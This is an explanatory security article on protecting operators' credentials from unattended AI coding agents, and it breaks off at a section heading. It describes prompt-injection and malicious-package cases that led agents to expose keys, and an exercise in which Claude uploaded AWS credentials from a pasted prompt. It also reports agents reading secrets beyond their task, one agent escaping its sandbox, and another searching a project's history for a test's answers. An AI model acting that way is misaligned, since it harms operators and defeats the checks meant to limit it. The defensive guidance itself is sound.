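# Keeping the operator's credentials away from AI coding agents that run unattended

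## What a coding agent inherits from the person who starts it

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and change code. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, add tests or move a project to a newer version of a library. Some of these jobs take hours, so a developer may start one in the evening and check the result the next morning. The agent normally runs from the account of the person who starts it, the operator. That account comes with credentials, which are the keys, tokens, passwords and login sessions that prove to a service who is calling. An agent started in the ordinary way can use many of these credentials, even though most of them have nothing to do with the job.

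### How an agent runs commands

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a hybrid of conventional software and AI models. In a coding agent, the conventional part is the harness, the program that the developer starts. Anthropic describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, where it takes in text and produces text. The harness sends it the task and reads the reply. If the reply requests a command, the harness runs that command on the developer's machine and sends the output back to the model, which then produces the next request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of repairing failing tests, in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. A longer job takes dozens of such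 steps.

The commands are ordinary programs such as git, a compiler or a package manager, and they can start further programs. A package's install script can read a key file and send it to a stranger without the key passing through the model, so the agent can effectively read a credential if any process it starts can read it. A key can also leak when a command prints it, because the harness forwards the output to the company that runs the model. Anthropic points out in *Choose a sandbox environment* that a sandbox does not change what goes to the model.

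While the operator is present, the harness can ask for approval before it acts. Claude Code's manual mode does this before file edits and shell commands. In its auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag removes nearly all approval prompts. Under any of these settings, a run is unattended when nobody is present to approve or stop individual actions.

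Approval determines whether a command starts, while isolation limits what it can access as it runs. An operator who approves `npm test` has approved whatever the test scripts do, including reading any file the account can read. Anthropic tells users to run sessions with the skip-permissions flag only inside an isolated environment, and recommends isolation as an extra layer of protection for unattended runs in auto mode.

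### Where the credentials sit

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Linux and macOS mostly decide access by user account, so a program running under the developer's account can open the files that the developer can open. The harness also receives a copy of the terminal's environment variables, which are named values that programs use for settings and often for keys. By default, the commands it starts receive them too, so the agent can use keys that nobody deliberately gave it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the established term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and privileges that come with the environment a program runs in.

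Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists many of the files that hold credentials. Together with the places that are not files, the usual locations are:

| Place | Typical contents | How a command gets at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variables | API keys, database passwords | The command already has a copy |
| Home directory | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.kube/config`, keys in `~/.ssh` | Opens the file |
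| Project folder | `.env`, `.npmrc`, `*.pem`, service-account files | Opens the file, in the folder where the agent works |
| System keychain | Saved passwords and login tokens | Requests the item, or runs a tool that has access to it |
| Logged-in command-line tools | Sessions with GitHub, a cloud provider or a package registry | Runs the tool |
| Browser | Sessions on every site where the developer is signed in | Controls the browser, or reads its profile folder |
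| Signing program | Unlocked private keys in memory | Connects to the program's socket, a local communication endpoint |
| Cloud machine identity | The permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a rented machine | Requests a token from an address on the machine's local network |

Confining the agent to the project folder removes only some of the items on this list, because projects contain secrets too. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose them.

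A keychain also offers only limited protection. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the command-line tool `gh` saves its login token in the system credential store, or in a plain text file if it finds no store or has trouble using it. Using the store leaves no token file to steal, but `gh` still fetches the token for anyone who runs it from the operator's account, including an agent, and `gh auth token` prints it.

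Some protections still limit which credentials the agent can use. A passphrase makes a copied SSH key file useless on its own, a hardware key may need a touch, and macOS may ask the user before it releases a keychain item to an unfamiliar program. During an overnight run, nobody is there to touch the hardware key or answer the prompt. The passphrase is the weakest of the three in practice, because developers often unlock the SSH key once and leave it unlocked in a signing program.

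Goel ran a small test of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could read and write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start pipelines. When the environment variables contained secrets, the agent accessed them in 10 of 10 runs, and they appeared in its output, logs or network requests every time. When Goel removed the secrets from the environment, the count fell to 0 of 10. The test used one model, now about a year old, on a synthetic task, so the 100% rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary runs leak secrets. The more useful result is that the agent completed its task in all 20 runs, so it didn't need the secrets.

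### Tokens, scopes and borrowed authority

Many of the credentials in the table are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other party in possession can. The holder does not have to prove possession of a secret key as well. A program sends the token as a line of text in the header of a web request, and the service checks the text. If an agent copies a token from a `.env` file into a public bug report, a stranger can paste it into a request from another country and get the same access as the developer, until the token expires or someone revokes it. (Some services add checks of their own, for instance on the caller's network address.)

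The stranger's options then depend on the token's scope, meaning the resources and actions to which the issuing service limits it. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that scopes grant nothing beyond what the user already has, but they can still be very wide. The `repo` scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, along with collaborators, deployment statuses, webhooks, and an organisation's projects and team memberships. The `gh` login includes this scope, and *gh auth refresh* lists it among the three that a user cannot remove. An agent that uses `gh` to correct a typo in one repository can therefore write to every private repository that the developer can write to.

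That arrangement breaks the principle of least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security, under which every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Following it mainly limits the damage an error or attack can do. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has to work out which one misused a privilege. For a coding agent that updates a library in one project, least privilege might mean permission to download packages and write to one branch. The agent would not get the token for publishing packages, which may be in the same project's `.npmrc`.

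Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has, while the confused deputy problem concerns on whose behalf the program uses it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

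Coding agents reproduce this situation almost exactly. Suppose an operator asks an agent to sort the new bug reports on a public project, and one report, written by a stranger, contains instructions to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. This is prompt injection, which is text that steers the agent against the operator's wishes and is usually hidden in something the agent reads. If the agent follows the instructions, GitHub serves the request because it comes with a valid token. The stranger never had access to the private repository, and no component malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

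Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A token that works for only one repository has some of the same effect, because an agent cannot use it to open a second repository, no matter who wrote the instruction.

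### Reading a key and using it

A coding agent can use a key that it cannot read. This can happen with SSH, the protocol many developers use to log in to servers and push code. Its standard signing program is called `ssh-agent`, though it has no AI in it. OpenSSH's *ssh-agent(1)* describes it as a program that holds private keys and that other programs find through an environment variable, `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. Unless the user sets a limit, a key stays loaded for as long as the program runs, so a key that a developer unlocks at nine in the morning can still be available at midnight.

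Suppose the coding agent now runs `ssh -T git@github.com`, a harmless command that tests a login. The `ssh` program looks up the variable, connects to the signing program's socket, and sends the public half of the key and the data to sign. The signing program signs the data with the private half, which stays inside the program, and returns only the signature. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) defines the message format. GitHub checks the signature, accepts the login, and replies with a greeting that includes the developer's username. If the coding agent runs `git push` instead, the same exchange lets it change code in any repository where that key has write access.

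File permissions do not stop a coding agent from using the ssh-agent socket, because they restrict it to the current user and the coding agent runs as that user. OpenSSH describes the socket as "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". Developers can also forward the connection to a remote server. GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding* cautions that such servers get no direct access to the keys but "will be able to use them as you while the connection is established".

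Tokens can work the same way. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the real token to each outgoing request, so the agent can use the service without the token ever entering the sandbox.

Making a credential unreadable prevents the agent, or an attacker steering it, from taking a copy, and access ends when the connection does. But during the run, the agent can do as much damage through a signing program as it could with the key itself, such as deleting a branch or downloading a private repository. Conversely, a token that can only read one public repository does little harm even if the agent prints it in full. An operator therefore has to decide separately whether the agent can read a credential and how much authority the agent can use.

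### Kinds of sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. There are five common kinds:

- Operating-system restrictions use features such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux to confine a process on the developer's own machine. NVIDIA favours controls at this level over checks inside the harness because they also cover every program that a command starts in turn. Coverage depends on what goes inside: Claude Code's built-in version confines shell commands, while its file tools and some helper programs run outside it.
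- A container gives the agent its own view of the file system, processes and network, but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host. A flaw in the kernel could let code escape.
- gVisor puts a layer between a container and that kernel and handles most system calls itself. Anthropic puts the cost at roughly nothing for pure computation and up to 10 to 200 times slower for work that constantly opens and closes files.
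- A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. It need not be slow to start: Firecracker, a lightweight design, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds.
- A hosted session is a sandbox on a provider's computers. In Anthropic's version, a virtual machine runs the agent, and a proxy outside it keeps the operator's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside.

The safety of credentials often depends less on how strongly a sandbox is isolated than on what the operator shares with it. An agent in a virtual machine with the developer's home directory mounted can read the same `~/.aws/credentials` file as an agent running directly on the laptop, and an agent in a container with access to the `ssh-agent` socket can log in to GitHub as the developer.

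## How credentials are leaked or misused during a run

Credentials that an agent can reach may leak through an attack or by accident. An attacker can hide instructions in text that the agent reads, trick the operator into pasting them in, or publish a software package that steals keys when someone installs it. Even without an attacker, an agent may open more credentials than its task needs, or copy a secret into a file that later becomes public. During an unattended run, nobody is there to notice an odd command and stop it, so the damage depends mostly on what the agent could reach when the operator left.

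### Hidden instructions in what the agent reads

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its operator did not write, such as bug reports, web pages and library documentation, and any of it can contain a prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's automation service. Strangers can write bug reports, pull request descriptions and comments on a public project, and the agent read this text on a machine that also held the project's secrets. The action could strip secrets from the environment of the shell commands it ran, but its file-reading tool had no such protection and could open a system file that exposes a process's environment variables. An injection in a stranger's comment could therefore make the agent read the project's Anthropic API key, and possibly other credentials on the machine. Anthropic fixed the flaw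 in Claude Code 2.1.128. Microsoft found it through its own research, so the case is not evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The chance that a prompt injection succeeds depends on the model and on how many tries the attacker gets. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them as they went, the success rate rose to around 5–6%. These figures date from May 2026 and Anthropic has released newer models since, so they are a baseline rather than a current rate. They also cover prompt injection in general, not the probability of losing a key.

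The higher figure is probably more relevant to an overnight job that reads a public bug tracker, because an attacker can file another bug report with almost no effort, and the agent's public replies may show how the last attempt went. Strangers have far fewer chances to attack a job that reads only the operator's own code.

A successful injection can also outlast the run. Coding agents load instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` when they start. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a malicious pull request or the agent itself can alter these files. Text injected into one of them will still steer the agent in later runs. The operator may not find the injection by reading the log. Anthropic points out that once an injection has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

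### Harmful instructions that the operator pastes in

Sometimes the operator unknowingly gives the agent harmful instructions. In February 2026, in an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it, and the employee started Claude Code with it. Most of the prompt read like a routine task, but the set-up steps included instructions to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

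Anthropic's model-level defences had nothing to detect in the exercise because the user had supplied the instruction to upload a key. These defences, which include training against prompt injection and classifiers that screen for it, rely on comparing instructions with what the user intended. The same instruction on a web page would stand out because the user never asked for it, but here Claude's actions matched the request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, though a careful one might have asked why a set-up step involved uploading a key.

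The figure of 24 in 25 comes from repeated runs of one prompt. It shows that the model almost always complied once it was given the prompt, but it doesn't measure how many operators would fall for such an email. Anthropic concluded that only the environment can reliably defend against this, through network rules that block the upload and file boundaries that keep the credentials folder out of reach. The risk is particularly relevant to overnight jobs, because their instructions are long and people may assemble them from templates, colleagues' notes and examples they find online.

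After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The prompt had needed a person to paste it in, but now an agent might read it without anyone doing so. Anthropic added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if that happened.

### Malicious packages

An attacker can also steal credentials without steering the model, by hiding malicious code in a package's install script, which npm and other package managers can run automatically. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with roughly four million downloads a week. Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, describes this attack, known as s1ngularity, in detail.

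The install script searched macOS and Linux machines for `.env` files, SSH keys, cloud settings, GitHub and npm tokens, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked for three coding agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and had it list files likely to hold secrets. The script then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, using a login already on the machine. The attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, which exposed the secrets in those too. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-detection tools, counted 2,349 distinct secrets across 1,079 repositories, according to Docker. More than 1,100 of the secrets still worked at the time of the analysis.

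The s1ngularity theft depended on the script running from the same account that held the developer's keys, not on its use of coding agents, since the script could search a disk without one. An overnight agent recreates that situation whenever it installs or updates a library from such an account, and one update can bring in many other packages that nobody has reviewed. Asking for approval would not have helped much, because most developers would approve `npm install`. A list of permitted network destinations might also have failed, since the data went to GitHub, which a coding job often has to reach.

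In some cases, opening a project was enough to run an attacker's code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a developer copied a repository to review a proposed change, and Claude Code ran a command from the repository's settings file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. GitGuardian (2026) describes similar flaws that Check Point Research disclosed in February, which meant a developer could lose an API key by opening a repository. Anthropic's fix was to ignore a project's settings until the user has accepted the folder. This still relies on the user's judgement, and an operator who runs an overnight job on an unfamiliar repository has to decide whether to trust it before leaving.

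### An agent that takes more than its task needs

Credentials can leave the machine during ordinary work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that the security company NordLayer found with its AI-monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab token in a configuration file, but the file also contained production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to the outside company that runs the model.

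The assistant then started work in a fresh copy of the project. The file was missing there, so the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. After that, it acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

For most of this time, the assistant was arguably following its instructions, which pointed to that file. Many developers would also open a whole file to find one line. The assistant had no memory of earlier sessions, so the same instructions caused the same leak repeatedly. As far as TechRadar reports, the credentials reached only the AI provider, which is much less serious than publication. This is a single case from a company that sells monitoring, and it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The most useful detail for an operator is that the assistant went searching when the file was missing. If an operator removes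 one key but leaves others within reach, the agent may simply turn to those.

In NordLayer's second case, which involved no secret file, an employee could not reach some company documentation through the assistant's official connection and asked whether an API token would work instead. The assistant confirmed that it did. The company had restricted the official connection, but the employee's account still had permission to create a token.

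Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in Claude, which has escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic expects more capable models to make fewer plain mistakes but to be better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Claude Code's auto mode stops about 83% of such overeager actions before they run. Removing the secrets from the agent's environment, as Goel did, is more dependable.

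### Secrets left in settings, transcripts and commits

A secret can also leak long after a run has ended, from a file that the agent or its harness wrote. In the best-documented example, Claude Code saves the secret in a permission rule. When a user approves a command by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. Some rules contain a general pattern, but others contain the exact command, including any password in it, in plain text.

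In the first days of November 2026, the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of those copies, 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one real secret, and together they held 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 logins for public servers, some with full administrator rights, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro then widened the search to older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. That brought the total to 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories.

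Menow's *Claude Code* explains that Apiiro classified values as secrets by their format and context and did not test whether any of them worked. One organisation that Apiiro warned confirmed that its key had been live. It is unknown how many of the others worked, so the totals count apparent credentials, not credentials confirmed to work.

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of Git by adding its name to the developer's personal list of ignored files when it creates the file. But that list stays on one computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that the list doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine, or a file that someone has already committed.

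Claude Code probably wrote most of the secrets into the exposed files and, in about half of the affected repositories, also helped to commit them. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued instead that people must have created the files by hand and checked them in. But GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 of the leaks and found every secret inside a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Apiiro also found that Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

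An overnight run will rarely add rules in this way, because nobody is there to click. But it inherits the rules from daytime sessions, because the file is in the project folder, which a sandbox normally shares with the agent. The agent can read the old passwords in the file and may commit it along with its other changes. Automatic approval doesn't guarantee that no new entries are added. Cherny agreed with a reader that the same exposure could occur in auto mode.

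Secret scanners catch only some of this. The open-source scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files, missing half. TruffleHog, another popular scanner, flagged 643 and missed 43%. Neither flagged 215 of the files (19%). These programs look for known key formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string, but a database password in the middle of a command can look like any other word. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced that GitHub now scans outside agents' code by default and that the agent tries to fix any problem before finalising its pull request. This is a useful second check, but Apiiro's results are a reason not to rely on scanning alone. Blocking the settings file by name avoids the need to recognise its contents. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes a server rule that rejects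 any attempt to add the file, but the rule does not cover changes to copies already in the repository.

GitGuardian published a much larger count on 9 November. It covered everything developers had pushed to public GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, whereas Apiiro had mainly looked at what was still exposed. Infobae reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials from the same settings file, of which 5,343, or 17%, worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen by 92%, to 959, by October. GitGuardian does not know why it fell. Keys that leaked in the spring may still be in use.

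Similar leaks occur outside GitHub and in other kinds of file. The security company Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on the npm registry and found the settings file in 428 of them. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of the files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. GitGuardian found one token for the web-services company Cloudflare in 559 versions of one image on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers. Radware's *The New .env* counted hundreds of public projects with a live password or key in an instruction file that developers write for their agents. Apiiro found secrets in agents' memory files and in the handover notes that agents write for later sessions.

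*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a key enters the text a model works with, the surrounding software may copy it into the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error reports. Much of that software exists to keep and retrieve information, so the operator may have trouble finding every copy.

A secret deleted from a project remains in the project's history, where attackers now search with their own agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test in which GitGuardian pointed an attack agent at a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that the developer had removed in the next commit. In a real intrusion that Microsoft disclosed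 in early November, an attacker's agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked application secret, and started pulling data from the victim's cloud key store five minutes after the search began.

Many owners are far slower to react. GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Apiiro advises replacing every credential that the settings file has ever held before cleaning up the files.

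### Whether agents leak more than developers do

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian's annual report, published in March, found a leak rate of 3.2% for public GitHub commits that name Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits on GitHub. This finding is widely repeated as a broader claim that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the normal rate, but the 3.2% figure does not cover other coding agents or any work with Claude Code that the developer did not label.

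Docker describes a plausible mechanism. An agent that has to connect a program to an online service reads the project's `.env` file to learn the key's name, then writes the real value into a test or configuration file where a dummy value belonged. GitGuardian's figures cannot show how often this happens, because the two groups of commits probably differ in other ways. Commits written with an agent may be longer, and so more likely to contain a secret. The people who make them may be less experienced, or may more often be building small applications around paid services, which need keys. In some cases the user will have pasted the key into the prompt. GitGuardian itself stresses that the human factor remains critical.

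A better test would follow the same developers on similar tasks, with and without an agent, and record where each leaked key came from. Keeping files that contain keys out of the sandbox should lower the leak rate if agents mostly leak keys they find in those files, but it will do much less if users mostly hand the keys over themselves.

### What stops each route

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox helps against all five routes, but it does not completely stop every one. The table lists the routes from easiest to hardest to stop.

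| Route | Main defence | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes more than it needs | Keep credentials that the job does not need out of the sandbox | Careless use of the few that it does need |
| Secrets end up in settings, transcripts or commits | Give the agent a worthless stand-in for each key, and clear old secrets out of the project | Leaks of secrets that arrive another way, for example in a program's output |
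| Malicious package | Withhold credentials and restrict the network | The package's code can use any access that the agent has |
| Operator pastes in harmful instructions | The same, and read the whole prompt before starting | The agent can misuse its access, and model-level defences are unlikely to object |
| Hidden instructions | The same, and narrow what each remaining credential can do | Anything that those credentials permit |

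The order of the last three is a matter of judgement, since each can turn the job's own credentials against the operator. Hidden instructions come last because the operator has the least control over them. A developer can install fixed versions of packages and read a prompt before using it, but an agent that sorts bug reports has to read text written by strangers.

Kenney and colleagues came to a broadly similar order when they estimated how much it would help to move keys into a vault outside the agent's environment. They rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. With the vault in place, the score for an agent or intruder finding credentials in the running environment fell from 20 to 4, the score for leaks through logs and error messages fell from 16 to 8, and the score for hidden instructions fell from 25 to 12. The score for connections with more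 authority than they need fell least in proportion, from 20 to 15. The scores are judgements, not measurements, by researchers at Corvic AI, the company behind the vault. Whatever the exact scores, the vault helps less with excess authority because a token that can write to a repository can still do so from inside it.

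## Deciding which credentials an overnight job needs

Operators can remove most excess authority before a run by giving the agent a scoped credential set, a short list of limited credentials chosen for one job, instead of everything their account has. The operator lists the credentials they hold and the actions the job requires, matches each action to the narrowest credential that permits it, and withholds the rest. For an agent that fixes failing tests, upgrades a library and proposes the change for review, the set usually consists of a model key with a spending cap, access to one repository, and read-only access for downloading packages.

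### Listing what the operator holds

Environment variables are the obvious place to start listing the credentials an agent can reach, but they are only a small part of the list. Permit.io's *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization* argues that most teams count only the credentials they gave the agent on purpose and overlook logged-in command-line tools, browser sessions, tokens stored for a project's build pipeline, and MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting outside tools to an agent, and an MCP server often has its own login to the service behind it. Permit.io sells authorisation software, so it has an interest in making the list long, but all four are common on developers' machines.

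A few commands find many of the entries:

- `bash -c 'compgen -e'` prints the names of environment variables without their values.
- `ssh-add -l` lists the keys loaded in `ssh-agent`.
- `gh auth status`, `gcloud auth list` and `kubectl config get-contexts` show which accounts and server clusters the command-line tools are set up to use.

The operator also has to check for credential files. Anthropic's list includes some that are easy to forget, such as `~/.docker/config.json`, `~/.azure/`, `.pypirc` and the Google Cloud login file under `~/.config/gcloud`. A search like this rarely turns up email accounts or password managers, so the operator has to add them from memory.

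Each entry in the list of credentials should give the name of the service, what the credential permits, how to revoke it, and whether it can be used to obtain other credentials. It should not include the credential itself, because a list of working keys is one more secret to protect. Making the list by hand is better than asking a coding agent for it, because an agent that searches for credentials will probably read some of them and send them to the model provider.

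Whether a credential gives access to others is the easiest of these to get wrong. An email account may look less dangerous than a database password, but many services send password-reset links by email. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, points out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a short-lived token offers little protection if the agent can also read the refresh token used to get new ones.

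The list should also cover credentials that the operator can use but has never seen. Many projects have a pipeline, a set of automated steps that tests or deploys the code after a developer pushes a change, and the pipeline often has its own credentials. If an agent can edit a script that the pipeline runs, it can use a deployment key even from a well-isolated sandbox. Goel describes such pipelines as a way for an agent to gain privileges that its own environment doesn't give it. In Goel's test of this, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all 10 runs, and in none of 10 after Goel added a policy check.

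### Writing down what the job must do

The description of the job should name actions and resources. "GitHub access" is too vague to match to a credential, whereas "push a new branch to the shop's repository" is specific enough. The example job has five actions:

1. Send requests to the model.
2. Read the code in one repository.
3. Download packages, including some that are private to the company.
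4. Run the tests, which use a database and call a payment service.
5. Push a branch and open a pull request, which is a proposal that a person reviews before merging it.

The description should also say where the job ends. Permit.io sorts an agent's actions into tiers, from reading files, through editing and opening pull requests, to merging, deploying, handling secrets and running destructive commands. It recommends human approval for merging, deploying and accessing secrets. Nobody can give that approval during an unattended run, so an operator who follows the recommendation has to end the overnight job at the pull request.

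A trial run shows whether the description is complete. The operator runs the test suite in a clean sandbox without credentials and looks at what fails. A failure may mean the job needs a real credential, but some programs refuse to start without an analytics key and then accept any made-up value. The trial can also miss a credential the job needs, because some test suites skip the tests whose credentials are absent and still report success. The operator should therefore compare the number of skipped tests with the number in a normal run. Otherwise the agent may report in the morning that everything passes when the payment tests never ran.

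### Matching each action to a credential

For each action, the operator can work through four questions and stop at the first yes:

1. Does the action work without a credential?
2. Can a local substitute take the place of the real service?
3. Can the operator or the host do this step before the run starts or after it ends?
4. Will the service issue a credential that covers only this action on this resource?

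If all four answers are no, the action does not belong in the overnight job. A limited credential comes last because somebody has to create, store and revoke it, and the agent can still misuse it. A substitute avoids most of that work, and the agent can't damage a real service through it.

It is safer to start with an empty sandbox and add credentials than to start with the full account and remove them, because any credential the operator forgets is left out of the sandbox. This seems to slow the job only slightly. In Goel's test, removing secrets from the environment ended the leaks and added about 23 seconds. In a separate scenario, screening repository files for injected instructions only reduced unsafe runs from 9 in 10 to 5 in 10. The two scenarios posed different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it favours removing credentials over trying to catch every bad instruction.

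The table below applies the four questions to fifteen example credentials that a web developer might hold. "Replaced" means that the agent gets what it needs without a real credential.

| Credential | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login to the model provider | Limited | The agent needs a model, so it gets a separate key with a spending cap |
| GitHub login that reaches every repository | Limited | A token for one repository is enough to push a branch and open a pull request |
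| Login to the company's private package registry | Limited | The agent needs to download packages but never to upload them |
| Password for the shared test database | Replaced | The tests can use a local database with synthetic data |
| Test key for the payment service | Replaced | The tests can use recorded responses |
| Login to the container registry | Replaced | The host downloads the container image before the run |
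| Login to the bug tracker | Replaced | The operator copies the relevant reports into the task |
| SSH key | Withheld | It may open other repositories and servers, and the GitHub token already covers the push |
| npm token for publishing packages | Withheld | Public packages download without a token |
| Production database password | Withheld | No step in the job uses production data |
| Cloud provider keys | Withheld | The job does not read or change cloud resources |
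| Login to the server cluster | Withheld | Deployment comes after review |
| Email account | Withheld | It can reset the passwords of other accounts |
| Browser profile | Withheld | It contains sessions on unrelated sites |
| Password manager | Withheld | It would give the agent most of the other credentials in this table |

This leaves three limited credentials out of fifteen. If the project uses only public packages, the agent doesn't need the registry token either, only network access to the public registry. The exact permissions the GitHub token needs depend on how the repository is set up.

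The spending cap on the model key limits the charges if an agent repeats a failing step for hours or a thief copies the key. A budget in the harness can limit a stuck agent's spending but not a thief's, because the thief does not use that harness. The cap therefore belongs with the model provider or in a gateway, a proxy outside the sandbox that forwards the agent's requests and counts their cost. The operator should check that reaching the limit blocks further requests and does not merely trigger a warning email.

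Some platforms cannot enforce a hard spending cap. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform for running agents in companies and lists hard spending caps among the platform's unfinished features. A gateway can enforce the cap instead, but it needs protection too. Anthropic suggests LiteLLM as one gateway that can add credentials and limit the rate of requests. Permit.io cites research by Obsidian Security on a LiteLLM flaw that let someone with low-level access gain administrator control, then forge tool calls to agents such as Claude Code. The gateway's administrator login should therefore stay outside the sandbox, and the key inside should only allow requests for model output.

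### Replacing real services

A local database is usually the easiest substitute. The operator runs it inside the sandbox with a password that works nowhere else, and fills it with synthetic data, meaning invented records with the same structure as the real ones. Invented records are safer than a copy of production with the names removed, because the copy's comment fields and old log entries can still contain personal details or even keys. But invented records are often too tidy. Real customers leave fields blank, enter very long addresses and register twice, so it helps to include awkward cases from past bugs.

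For outside services, the tests can use recorded responses. Libraries such as VCR for Ruby and vcrpy for Python save a real exchange with a service the first time a test runs, then replay the saved response in later runs. The operator makes the recordings before the job starts, using a real test key that never enters the sandbox. The operator needs to check the recordings before the agent gets them, because they can include the key from the request header or a token from the response.

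Recordings work less well when the job changes the code that calls the service. If the agent upgrades the payment company's library, the new version may send a slightly different request, and the replay tool will find no match. Even when it finds one, the test shows only that the new code can handle an old response. For such jobs, the operator can issue a key for the service's test mode, provided that the key cannot move money or read customer records, or can leave those few tests for the morning.

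With a pre-filled package cache, the agent doesn't need a registry token and may not need to connect to the registry at all. The host downloads the packages beforehand, and the agent installs them from disk, for example with `npm ci --offline`. This suits a job that fixes tests with the existing packages. Upgrades are more awkward because the new version brings its own dependencies and the agent may have to try several versions before the tests pass. The operator can download the likely candidates in advance, but if the packages are private, a read-only token is often simpler.

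An operator who fills the cache from an ordinary terminal exposes their account to malicious install scripts like the one in the s1ngularity attack. It is safer to fill the cache in a separate container that has only the registry token, with install scripts switched off. npm has an `--ignore-scripts` option for this. For Python, `pip download --only-binary=:all:` avoids source packages, which can run code while pip prepares them.

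Substitutes for credentials offer only limited protection. For example, copying bug reports into the task keeps the tracker's login out of the sandbox, but a stranger's report can still contain a prompt injection. An agent that follows the injection will at least have no tracker account to misuse. Anthropic similarly recommends trying outside tools first on fake data in a contained environment.

### What to keep out of unattended work

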